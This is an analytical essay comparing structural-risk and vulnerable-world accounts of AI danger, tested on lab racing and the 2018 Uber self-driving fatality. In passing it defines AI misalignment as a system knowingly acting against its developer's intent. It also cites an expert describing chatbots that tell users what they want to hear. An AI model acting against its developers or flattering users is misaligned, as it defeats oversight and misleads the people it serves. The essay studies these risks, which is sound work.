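# Structural Risk and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis: Two Explanations of Danger from AI, Tested on Lab Racing

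## What the two accounts say about where danger comes from

The structural perspective and the vulnerable world hypothesis both explain how a technology can do great harm that hardly anyone wants. Both came from people around the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay for the website Lawfare, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) traced much of the danger from AI to the incentives and social conditions under which people build and use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether an invention in any field might make the ruin of civilization likely in a world as loosely governed as ours. Both accounts bear on the race among frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Bostrom was not writing mainly about AI, but he gives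 a race to build superintelligent machines as an example in a footnote.

### Accidents, misuse and the last step

By 2019, people commonly divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda for machine learning, defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from a system, for instance because its designers gave it the wrong objective function (the quantity the system learns to maximize). The paper discusses accidents as problems with existing techniques, and argues that talk of superintelligent machines could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when people intend harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic recordings, and the fear that a drone able to recognize its target could be used as a flying bomb.

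The division between accidents and misuse matters in practice because the two have different remedies. People who worry about accidents try to make algorithms interpretable, so that humans have some insight into their behaviour, and robust, so that they do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances. People who worry about misuse borrow from biotechnology and discuss reviewing research before publication or keeping powerful tools from people who would misuse them. Later schemes have added categories, but they still sort risks by what a person or system intended or knew. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, from accidents, where neither the people nor the system realize what their decisions will lead to. Its examples of accidents include Mariner 1, an 80-million-dollar spacecraft that crashed because of a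 missing hyphen in its guidance code.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe found the division of risks into accidents and misuse useful but much too narrow. Analysts who use it tend to look at the last step in the chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved in an unintended way. Their policies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, then target that step too. The chain is often much longer, so governments could intervene at many more points.

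Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the railways of 1914. On a prominent reading of how the First World War began, European armies depended on railway timetables that interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Governments that were acting defensively and were unsure of their neighbours' intentions therefore had little room to wait or to mobilize only partly. On this reading, the railways made the war both more likely and larger, even though they were neither misused nor faulty. Historians and political scientists still argue about how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case is weak evidence about 1914. But it still shows that a technology can raise the risk of a catastrophe while working exactly as its makers intended.

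### Two questions and a test

Social scientists use "structure" to mean the environment and incentives that surround a decision, and "agency" to mean the choices of a particular person or organization. Zwetsloot and Dafoe take the name of their approach from this distinction. Explaining harm as accident or misuse reflects an agency perspective, because it involves looking for one person or system whose changed behaviour would have prevented the harm. An analyst who takes the structural perspective asks two other questions.

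The question about AI's effect on structure is whether AI could shift political, social or economic conditions so that even well-intentioned and competent people come under pressure to make harmful or risky choices. The answer depends on whether the technology makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, whether dangerous capabilities spread easily, whether there are new trade-offs between a system's safety and its performance or between private gain and public harm, and whether competition starts to look winner-take-all. The best-developed example in 2019 was the fear that AI might expose nuclear second-strike forces, the weapons a state could use to answer a surprise attack. Similarly, if AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks early and to escalate fast in a crisis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also list milder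 harms. AI may favour big companies by increasing returns to scale, make it attractive to replace workers with capital, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. All of these harms could occur without a malfunction or an obvious wrongdoer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask how structure affects AI, and whether existing institutions and incentives cause risks that look at first like plain accidents or misuse. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which they attribute partly to career and market pressures on the engineers. They also quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons carry a serious accident risk, and thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". An army facing such an adversary may field a system that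 it considers unsafe, and better engineers would not remove the competitive pressure to do so.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains part of this in economic terms. Many harms from AI fall on third parties, and many are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so the company that creates a risk does not bear all of the resulting harm. The part that falls on others is a risk externality. Firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may also fall behind rivals that prioritize speed. "May" is appropriate here because the passage explains why incentives would favor speed but does not measure how strongly they do.

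Structural risk can also arise inside a single company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) adapts Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 complaint, arguing that warnings about AI have dealt almost exclusively with what the systems can do and have neglected the organizations that build them. It argues that a company can complete all its safety processes, from red-teaming (paying people to attack its own system) to model evaluations, and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow for this by including career pressure within organizations alongside market pressure. But they focus mostly on relations between organizations, and a remedy for problems between organizations will not always address problems within them, or the reverse.

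The two perspectives differ most sharply on whether changing one agent's behavior would reduce the risk. An analyst of misuse imagines changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient, competent or careful engineer. Both expect the change to make harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. They compare these situations to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than to ask which event set the snow moving, because on a steep enough slope some other event would have done it.

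Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as a starting assumption, so it needs checking in each case. The check requires judgment, because "about the same" is a matter of degree and the answer depends on who counts as an agent. A legislature is arguably one agent, and it can change the incentives of every company in a country at once by passing a liability law. If legislatures count, very few domestic risks pass the test. It seems best to apply the test only to agents who act within the incentives, and not to those who set them. The test also passes some risks that don't come from incentives. Suppose a thousand people each want to burn down the same forest. Stopping one of them changes the danger little, so it passes the test, even though circumstances aren't pushing any of them to do it. The test identifies risks with many possible causes, but it doesn't show whether bad incentives supply those causes,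 and Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't separate the two questions.

Because Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace the danger to incentives, their remedies aim to change those incentives. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and legal liability, which are well known and grudgingly accepted. The usual obstacle is that regulators lack money and competence. No authority stands above countries, so between them Zwetsloot and Dafoe turn to shared norms and institutions. These require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish whoever crosses them. They find some encouragement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, which held off destabilizing effects of new technologies "at least for a while".

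### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, because nobody has been especially careful.

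The hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, humanity will eventually acquire capabilities that make its own devastation "extremely likely", unless it has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. The meaning of this claim depends mostly on how he defines "devastation" and "semi-anarchic default condition".

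The semi-anarchic default condition is a world order with three features:

1. *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. *Limited capacity for global governance.* No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, above all where countries see vital security interests at stake.
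3. *Diverse motivations.* Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort to a substantial degree, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic" refers to a wider lack of control, which comes in degrees and exists among individuals as well as among states. Even well-run states, for example, fail to prevent every murder. That level of disorder is tolerable now, but it would not be if each murderer could kill everyone in a city.

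Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade, or something equally destructive. Bostrom estimates that a 15 per cent death toll would be more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic, as a share of the people then alive, and that world output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Although this threshold is high, he sets it far below extinction because he wants to know when staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks that even people who distrust state surveillance would accept a good deal of it to prevent losses on this scale.

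Bostrom does not argue in the article that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that it is false. A vulnerable world can also stop being vulnerable when someone finds an affordable defence.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a civilization could be vulnerable:

- *Type-1* ("easy nukes"). Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His illustration is a world in which anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials.
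- *Type-2a* ("safe first strike"). Powerful actors, usually states, are able to cause devastation and have incentives to use that ability. Bostrom includes cases in which they have incentives merely to run the risk of devastation.
- *Type-2b* ("worse global warming"). A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the combined damage amounts to devastation. No single one of them could bring it about.
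- *Type-0* ("surprising strangelets"). A technology carries a hidden risk, and devastation follows from its discovery by bad luck. The name comes from the remote possibility that a physics experiment might convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

Bostrom uses "stabilizing the world" to mean leaving the default condition in a way that keeps a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe, and he considers four ways to do it. Technological relinquishment would keep the dangerous capability from arriving. He has little hope for it as a general policy, since a complete halt to invention would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Preference modification would change the range of human motives. He expects it to give partial protection at best, though it would help more where only a handful of states hold the dangerous power.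 Preventive policing and global governance would fill the two gaps in government directly, and in his view a general ability to stabilize the world requires both, in far stronger forms than any that exist. He stops short of recommending them, noting that surveillance on that scale could help despots and that a world government could fall to a bad ideology with no rival left to show a better way. He does not settle whether the benefits outweigh such dangers.

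### How far "technology-centred" fits

Calling Bostrom's account technology-centred and the structural account social oversimplifies the contrast. Bostrom's urn metaphor is easy to read that way because each ball has its colour before anyone draws it, so the danger seems to belong to the technology itself.

Contrary to his urn picture, Bostrom's definitions of Type-1, Type-2a and Type-2b vulnerabilities all tie the danger to the semi-anarchic default condition. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would not count as a vulnerability in a world whose police could stop every bomber, so the same ball may be black in one world and grey in another. Only the definition of Type-0 does not mention that condition, and Bostrom takes care to exclude social causes from Type-0 as well.

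In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. Nine years later American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test named Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom asks what would have happened had the mistake been in the earlier calculation. That seems to be a case of an accident caused by bad physics. In a second version, the scientists know that there is a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and that ten more years of study would settle the matter, but they might go ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom classes this version as Type-2a, and reserves Type-0 for disasters that would have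 happened even if the actors had been well coordinated. The explosion and the deaths are the same in both versions, but the type changes because the people deciding are in a different strategic situation, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structure.

His broad use of the word "technology" further weakens the label "technology-centred". He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs, organizational techniques, ideologies and memes as possible black balls. One example he imagines is a scheme of economic incentives, built on cryptography, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger. If a way of organizing people can be a black ball, the label doesn't exclude much. He also traces civilization's exposure to "two structural properties of the contemporary world order", the gaps in preventive policing and in global governance.

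Bostrom applies something close to the counterfactual test. He writes that one actor who decides alone to be more careful may not help much against a Type-2a vulnerability and would do basically nothing against Type-1 or Type-2b. Where people take excessive risks because of a coordination problem, he doubts that appeals for voluntary restraint will have much effect and thinks the answer may have to be stronger global governance.

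Zwetsloot and Dafoe also examine technology closely. They ask how AI affects structure, which means asking how a technology changes incentives, and their railway example depends on an engineering fact about timetables. So in both accounts, technology changes what people can do and what they have an incentive to do, institutions fail to compensate, and ordinary people then do dangerous things. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if it came from unconnected researchers. Bostrom thanks Dafoe for comments, and both papers' acknowledgements include Miles Brundage, Carrick Flynn and Ben Garfinkel.

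The two accounts still differ in method. Bostrom mostly holds the world order fixed and varies the technology. His thought experiments keep the governments and motives of the twentieth century but change a physical or technical fact, such as making a bomb that needs only glass, metal and a battery, submarines that are easy to track, or a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. He finds that devastation would follow, then asks how far the world order would have to change to prevent it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold the technology roughly fixed and vary behaviour. They ask whether changing one agent's conduct would change the risk, and if it would not, they look for a change in the incentives that all the agents face. The contrast is imperfect because they also ask how AI affects structure, which involves comparing the world with and without some capability.

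The two accounts also describe structure at different scales. Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition is a coarse description of the whole planet. It covers countries with quite different liability laws, as well as companies that reward engineers for reporting faults and companies that punish them. For Zwetsloot and Dafoe, such details can be the whole explanation. Bostrom's three features are therefore little help in comparing two labs or two regulatory regimes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay, however, offers little to someone asking whether any arrangement short of world government could contain a certain weapon.

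The accounts differ most over how severe and how likely a harm must be to count. Bostrom counts only devastation, and only where it becomes extremely likely by default. Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold. They include any technology that raises the odds of harm, and they discuss eroded privacy, monopolistic markets and the death of one pedestrian alongside nuclear war. Many structural harms are therefore not evidence of a vulnerable world. The threshold also explains why Bostrom discusses remedies as extreme as constant surveillance of everyone. Nobody would propose that to prevent a monopoly, but readers may consider it if they accept that the alternative is hundreds of millions of deaths.

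### A way of looking or a kind of risk

The term "structural risk" came into general use after 2019, often as the name of a third category alongside accident and misuse. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for instance, lists accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Their essay had recommended a perspective to complement the existing ones, rather than a separate category of risk.

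In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) argued that structure is primarily a way of examining a risk, by asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely even among competent and well-meaning people. Any risk can be examined this way, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One can ask instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. In a footnote, they allowed that anyone may define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided the definition is explicit and one accepts that its edges are vague. Clarke wrote in a later comment that when things go wrong the cause may be malice, incompetence or incentives, that it is often a complicated mixture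 of all three, and that nobody knows quite what "mostly incentives" would mean.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or something comparable, is structural in the way that climate change is. He objected that "accident" excuses developers by suggesting that nobody could have foreseen the harm, when some of them almost certainly knew better. "Misuse" suggests a supervillain, whereas he expected somewhat selfish people who would accept a little existential risk for a large personal benefit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the words have the opposite connotations. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no specific person or organization was at fault. Krueger agreed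 that this was a good point about rhetoric. He still thought "structural" was often the better description, because talk of accidents leads people to expect that more careful developers would solve the problem, and to overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Both accounts have a point, as the counterfactual test shows. If we find that the risk would have stayed about the same had one company held back, we learn something about prevention, but we don't settle who deserves blame. Even if everyone else is cutting the same corner, an engineer who cuts it can still be blamed.

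Two years later, Shah was first author of a paper that did make structure a category. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, means to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches highly skilled people over a wide range of tasks. It names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organizations or AI systems that no one could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. This is Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test with AI systems added to the list of agents, and Dafoe is a co-author. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category", note that they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer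 is badly placed to supply, and leave them out of scope.

The paper is not quite consistent in how it treats structural risks. It says its four areas are "not a categorization", since they overlap and leave gaps, and that many real cases are likely to be mixtures. Yet it puts structural risks out of scope, which treats them as separable. It later defines them differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over so long a time that people could in principle counteract them. A nuclear crisis that escalates within hours fits this definition only if one counts the years in which the deterrent was growing less secure. The paper cites Bostrom's article under mistakes, which are also out of scope, as a reference for AI systems that might develop a harmful technology without realizing the harm. That use of the article covers something like Type-0 but leaves aside the types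 that depend on incentives.

The decision to leave structural risk out of scope is defensible, because a technical paper has to stop somewhere and no developer can write an arms treaty. Shah and colleagues add that methods for aligning models would give regulators something to require. But the paper proposes monitoring, access restrictions and stress tests against misuse and misalignment, and these take money and time. Whether a company in a close race will invest in them is a structural question about misuse and misalignment, and it gets lost if structure is treated as a separate category. Shah and colleagues do acknowledge the question near the beginning, where they warn of a race to the bottom on safety and call for broader consensus on standards.

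The categories in other schemes overlap in much the same way. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, calls structural risks a distinct category and then observes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He sorts structural risks by whether a social structure or an AI system comes first in the causal chain, and adds feedback loops, in which each keeps worsening the other. He admits that the sorting is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a separate heading for "competitive dynamics", defined as a race that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. Under that heading, one expert discusses chatbots that tell users whatever they want to hear and names competition as a major reason. A list that counts competition and flattering chatbots as separate risks includes both a cause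 and one of its effects.

Clarke and Whittlestone seem to be right, at least when the aim is explanation, though categories may still be useful for dividing up work. Bostrom's types call for the same caution, because he treats Type-0 as a limiting case of Type-1, and the atmosphere example changes type if one detail is added about what the scientists knew.

### Questions to put to a case

Neither account is much use as a set of labels to stick on events. Each becomes more useful as a series of questions, and the two series can be merged into four:

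1. *What does the technology make easy, and what does it make rewarding?* Bostrom's typology is sharpest here. Ease of destruction is the mark of Type-1. Reward is the mark of Type-2a when the actors are few and powerful, and of Type-2b when they are many and each does a little damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe supply finer questions about attack and defence, the spread of capabilities and winner-take-all competition.

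2. *What incentives do the people involved face, and where do those incentives come from?* Bostrom looks for motives with wide appeal, such as money or the fear of attack, that would move most normal people in the same position. Zwetsloot and Dafoe go down to careers, markets and the law of a particular country.

3. *Would the restraint of one agent lower the risk much?* If it would, the agency perspective may be enough. In a Type-0 case, Bostrom notes, caution on the part of the pivotal actor could help, provided that less careful actors do not rush in behind. If it would not, one still has to find out whether bad incentives are the reason or merely the large number of people who could do the harm.

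4. *Which measures does each account bring to notice?* From Zwetsloot and Dafoe come regulation, liability, competent agencies, and international norms with monitoring and penalties. From Bostrom come slower development of the most dangerous technologies, changes in the motives of those who hold the power, preventive policing and global governance. The lists meet at binding agreement between states. They are furthest apart over the surveillance of individuals, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe never propose and which Bostrom thinks might be necessary against a Type-1 vulnerability.

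## The 2018 Uber self-driving crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe blame the crash partly on career and market pressure. Their essay came out nine months before the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. That report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), supports part of their account and complicates the rest.

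### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object over the next four seconds. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It mostly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

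The software detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, and Uber had built in a one-second pause for such emergencies, called action suppression. During the pause, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the human operator had a chance to take over. Afterwards, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed if that could still prevent the collision. If it could not, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

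The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may somewhat overstate the system's performance.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her final glance lasted from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack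 of safeguards against inattention as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Accident, negligence or pressure

Good evidence supports calling the crash a technical accident. When Uber simulated it with software from September 2018, the car recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But prototypes are bound to have faults, and Uber could have anticipated this one. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. The faulty software does not explain why Uber sent the car down a city road at night with so few safeguards against its mistakes.

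Blaming the operator is also reasonable, up to a point, because Uber banned phones and she used one anyway. But people are very poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the NTSB calls the resulting inattention automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and in the few checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber removed the second employee who had sat beside the driver to log events. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

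Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees and saw internal documents, gives the fullest account of the pressure on the self-driving unit. The unit's leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it, and he had considered doing so, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). The leaders planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. Some staff also earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber said that only a few people received these bonuses and that it had since abolished them.

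Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The evidence for that motive is weaker than their wording suggests. The car had two automatic braking systems, one from the factory and one built by Uber. Uber and Volvo both gave technical reasons for switching off the factory system: its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two sources. The engineers' email about Uber's own system gave safety as the reason, since a sudden stop can cause a crash if other drivers are not paying attention. That worry had some basis, as 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless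 braking. The evidence linking the decision to the chief executive's ride is the timing and what employees believed. Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, say only that the wish to impress him was part of the motive.

The technical reasons do not rule out the structural explanation. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, and resumed testing in December 2018 with the factory braking on. If the company could solve the problem in nine months, it could have waited for the solution before testing at 45 mph. Pressure to show progress plausibly explains why it didn't. The removal of the second operator is better evidence of a trade-off between safety and faster progress, because Uber said the change let it put more cars on the road.

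### Whose restraint would have mattered

A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but the overall risk would have changed little, because other operators were breaking the same rule and Uber was hardly checking. The structural explanation therefore passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test when the test is applied to the overall risk rather than to this one crash.

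It does much worse when the agent is a senior manager. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the programme, warned Uber's leadership about the programme's safety, as Efrati reported in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller asked for a co-driver in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He also proposed cutting the fleet by up to 85 per cent and halting tests after every accident, MyJoyOnline reported. An executive with enough authority could have made all these changes, which would probably have greatly reduced the danger. The NTSB thought a second operator could spot hazards and remind the driver to watch the road.

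A defender of the structural reading could answer that a cautious executive would have fallen further behind, lost the project and been replaced by someone bolder. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. The same unit leaders restored the second operator after the crash, but by then a death and a suspension had changed their incentives, so their later caution doesn't show what they could have done before.

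A comparison with Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, also suggests that Uber's management contributed to the crash. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reported that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona, while Waymo reported an average of nearly 5,600 miles in California. The roads were different and the companies may have counted interventions differently, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Uber nevertheless chose to reduce its human supervision. Gizmodo reported that Miller, who had worked on Google's project, described an Uber car driving along a pavement for several metres and wrote that Waymo might have grounded its whole fleet for weeks over such behaviour. This is one former employee's expectation and not a record of what Waymo did, but he wrote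 it before the crash, when nobody yet had a reason to assign blame for it.

Uber and Waymo both wanted to bring self-driving taxis to market, and Waymo launched a commercial service in Arizona in December 2018. Market pressure alone therefore doesn't explain Uber's choices. But Uber was far behind and its self-driving unit was in danger of being shut down, so its managers had more reason to take risks. The comparison suggests that competition made shortcuts tempting and that management decided how many to take. It can't measure either influence, especially with only one death as evidence.

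### What to call it

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 post by Clarke and Whittlestone, gives the crash as an example of a risk with structural causes. It adds that "accident risk" also fits the case well, since the engineers showed some incompetence. Krueger objected in a comment that he found it hard to imagine the engineers didn't realize they were probably making the cars less safe. In his view, they chose looking good over safety, and perhaps told themselves that it would make little difference or that they had no choice because their livelihoods depended on it.

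Clarke mostly agreed. He had not meant that the crash was simply an accident, he replied, and if he wrote the post again he would say that it "can partly be described as an accident". The exchange under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also includes a scale borrowed from law:

- *Intent*: the person wants the harm.
- *Oblique intent*: the person knows that the harm will follow as a side effect.
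- *Recklessness*: the person knows that it might follow.
- *Negligence*: the person should have known that it might.
- *Accident*: nobody could have expected the person to know.

This scale is more useful than a choice between "accident" and "misuse" because it replaces a dispute over words with a question about what each person knew. The engineers' email counts somewhat against Krueger, since it suggests they thought suppressing hard braking was safer. If they did, negligence fits them better than recklessness, because they relied on operators to stay alert and should have known that people often don't. It is easier to argue that any executive who read Miller's warning and left the cars on the road was reckless. Almost nobody involved belongs at the bottom of the scale. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a statement attached to the report that the crash "was not an accident",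 because it was predictable except for the exact time and place.

However, the scale doesn't measure incentives. A reckless manager may be under intense pressure or none at all. The scale helps assign blame, but anyone trying to prevent the next crash still has to find out why the manager took the risk.

### The trouble with an explanation that always fits

The main weakness of structural explanation is that almost any harm has some incentive behind it. Uber's engineers wanted to keep well-paid jobs, its managers wanted to save their project, and even the operator had a reason to watch television, because it is dull to spend hours monitoring a car that usually drives itself. If finding an incentive were enough, every crash would be structural, and calling a crash structural would explain nothing. Clarke and Whittlestone avoid this problem because they treat structure as a perspective, which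 can apply to every case without harm. A claim that an incentive caused a crash needs evidence that a different incentive would have changed the outcome.

Uber's reforms don't provide that evidence. After the death, the company ended the bonuses, set up an independent safety department, brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and rewrote its braking rules, all within a short period. Nobody can tell which of these changes mattered, or whether any would have happened without the publicity.

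Pennsylvania provides a slightly better test. When Uber was testing in Pittsburgh before the crash, the state had no guidance for self-driving tests. In July 2018 it introduced a voluntary permit. Under the permit, companies that want to test above 25 mph must either put a second operator in the front of the car or give a lone operator enhanced training. By November 2019 all six developers testing in the state had obtained the permit, and all were using two operators. State officials told the NTSB that companies valued the permit as a stamp of approval. The permit seems to have given companies an incentive to test more safely, but the Tempe crash may have frightened them into the same precautions anyway.

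### Liability and regulation

Bostrom's typology doesn't apply to this case, because one death is far below his threshold for devastation. No plausible number of such crashes would reach that threshold, so even many of them would not amount to a Type-2b vulnerability. Arizona also had all the authority it needed, and its governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, so the case did not expose the kind of gap in government that worries Bostrom.

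The structural reading suggests remedies: liability that makes a company pay for harm to others, rules that also bind its competitors, and a regulator competent to enforce them. Liability had some effect here, since Uber settled a lawsuit with Herzberg's daughter and husband. But a settlement comes after the harm, so liability changes how a company behaves beforehand only if its managers take the cost into account.

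Before the crash, Arizona had very few rules for testing self-driving cars and required no application from companies that tested with an operator on board. An Uber document listed a "favorable regulatory environment" among the reasons for testing around Phoenix, according to Dailymotion's *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash*, a summary of New York Times reporting. Lax rules in one state can therefore attract tests that stricter states would restrict, which is an argument for a national standard.

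After investigating the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, require a safety report from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads and evaluate each report. These reports were voluntary, and by late 2019 only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone. The NTSB also urged Arizona to require companies to apply for permission to test and to include in their applications a plan for dealing with inattentive operators. As of November 2019, Arizona had not done so, and other developers could still test there as Uber had.

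Rules can also create bad incentives. California requires companies to report each year how often a human or the system ends autonomous driving. Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a company can improve this figure by letting the software stay in control for longer in doubtful situations, which makes the test more dangerous. A more cautious company may report more interventions and look worse. To notice this problem, regulators need a kind of competence that, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they often lack.

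## Weapons of mass destruction that anyone could make

Arizona suspended Uber's testing only after someone had died. A society can survive waiting for harm before it restricts cars, but it might not survive waiting for harm from a weapon that anyone could build. Bostrom calls the danger from such a weapon a Type-1 vulnerability, and he introduces it by changing one fact in the history of the atomic bomb.

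### Easy nukes

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found an easy way to make a bomb, such as sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

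Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Even if he convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories, the students and professors shut out of their field would wonder what the secret was. Some would work it out, and a few would tell colleagues to show that they knew. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. The government could try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the loss of a few cities leads to paid informants, police raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass and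 electricity.

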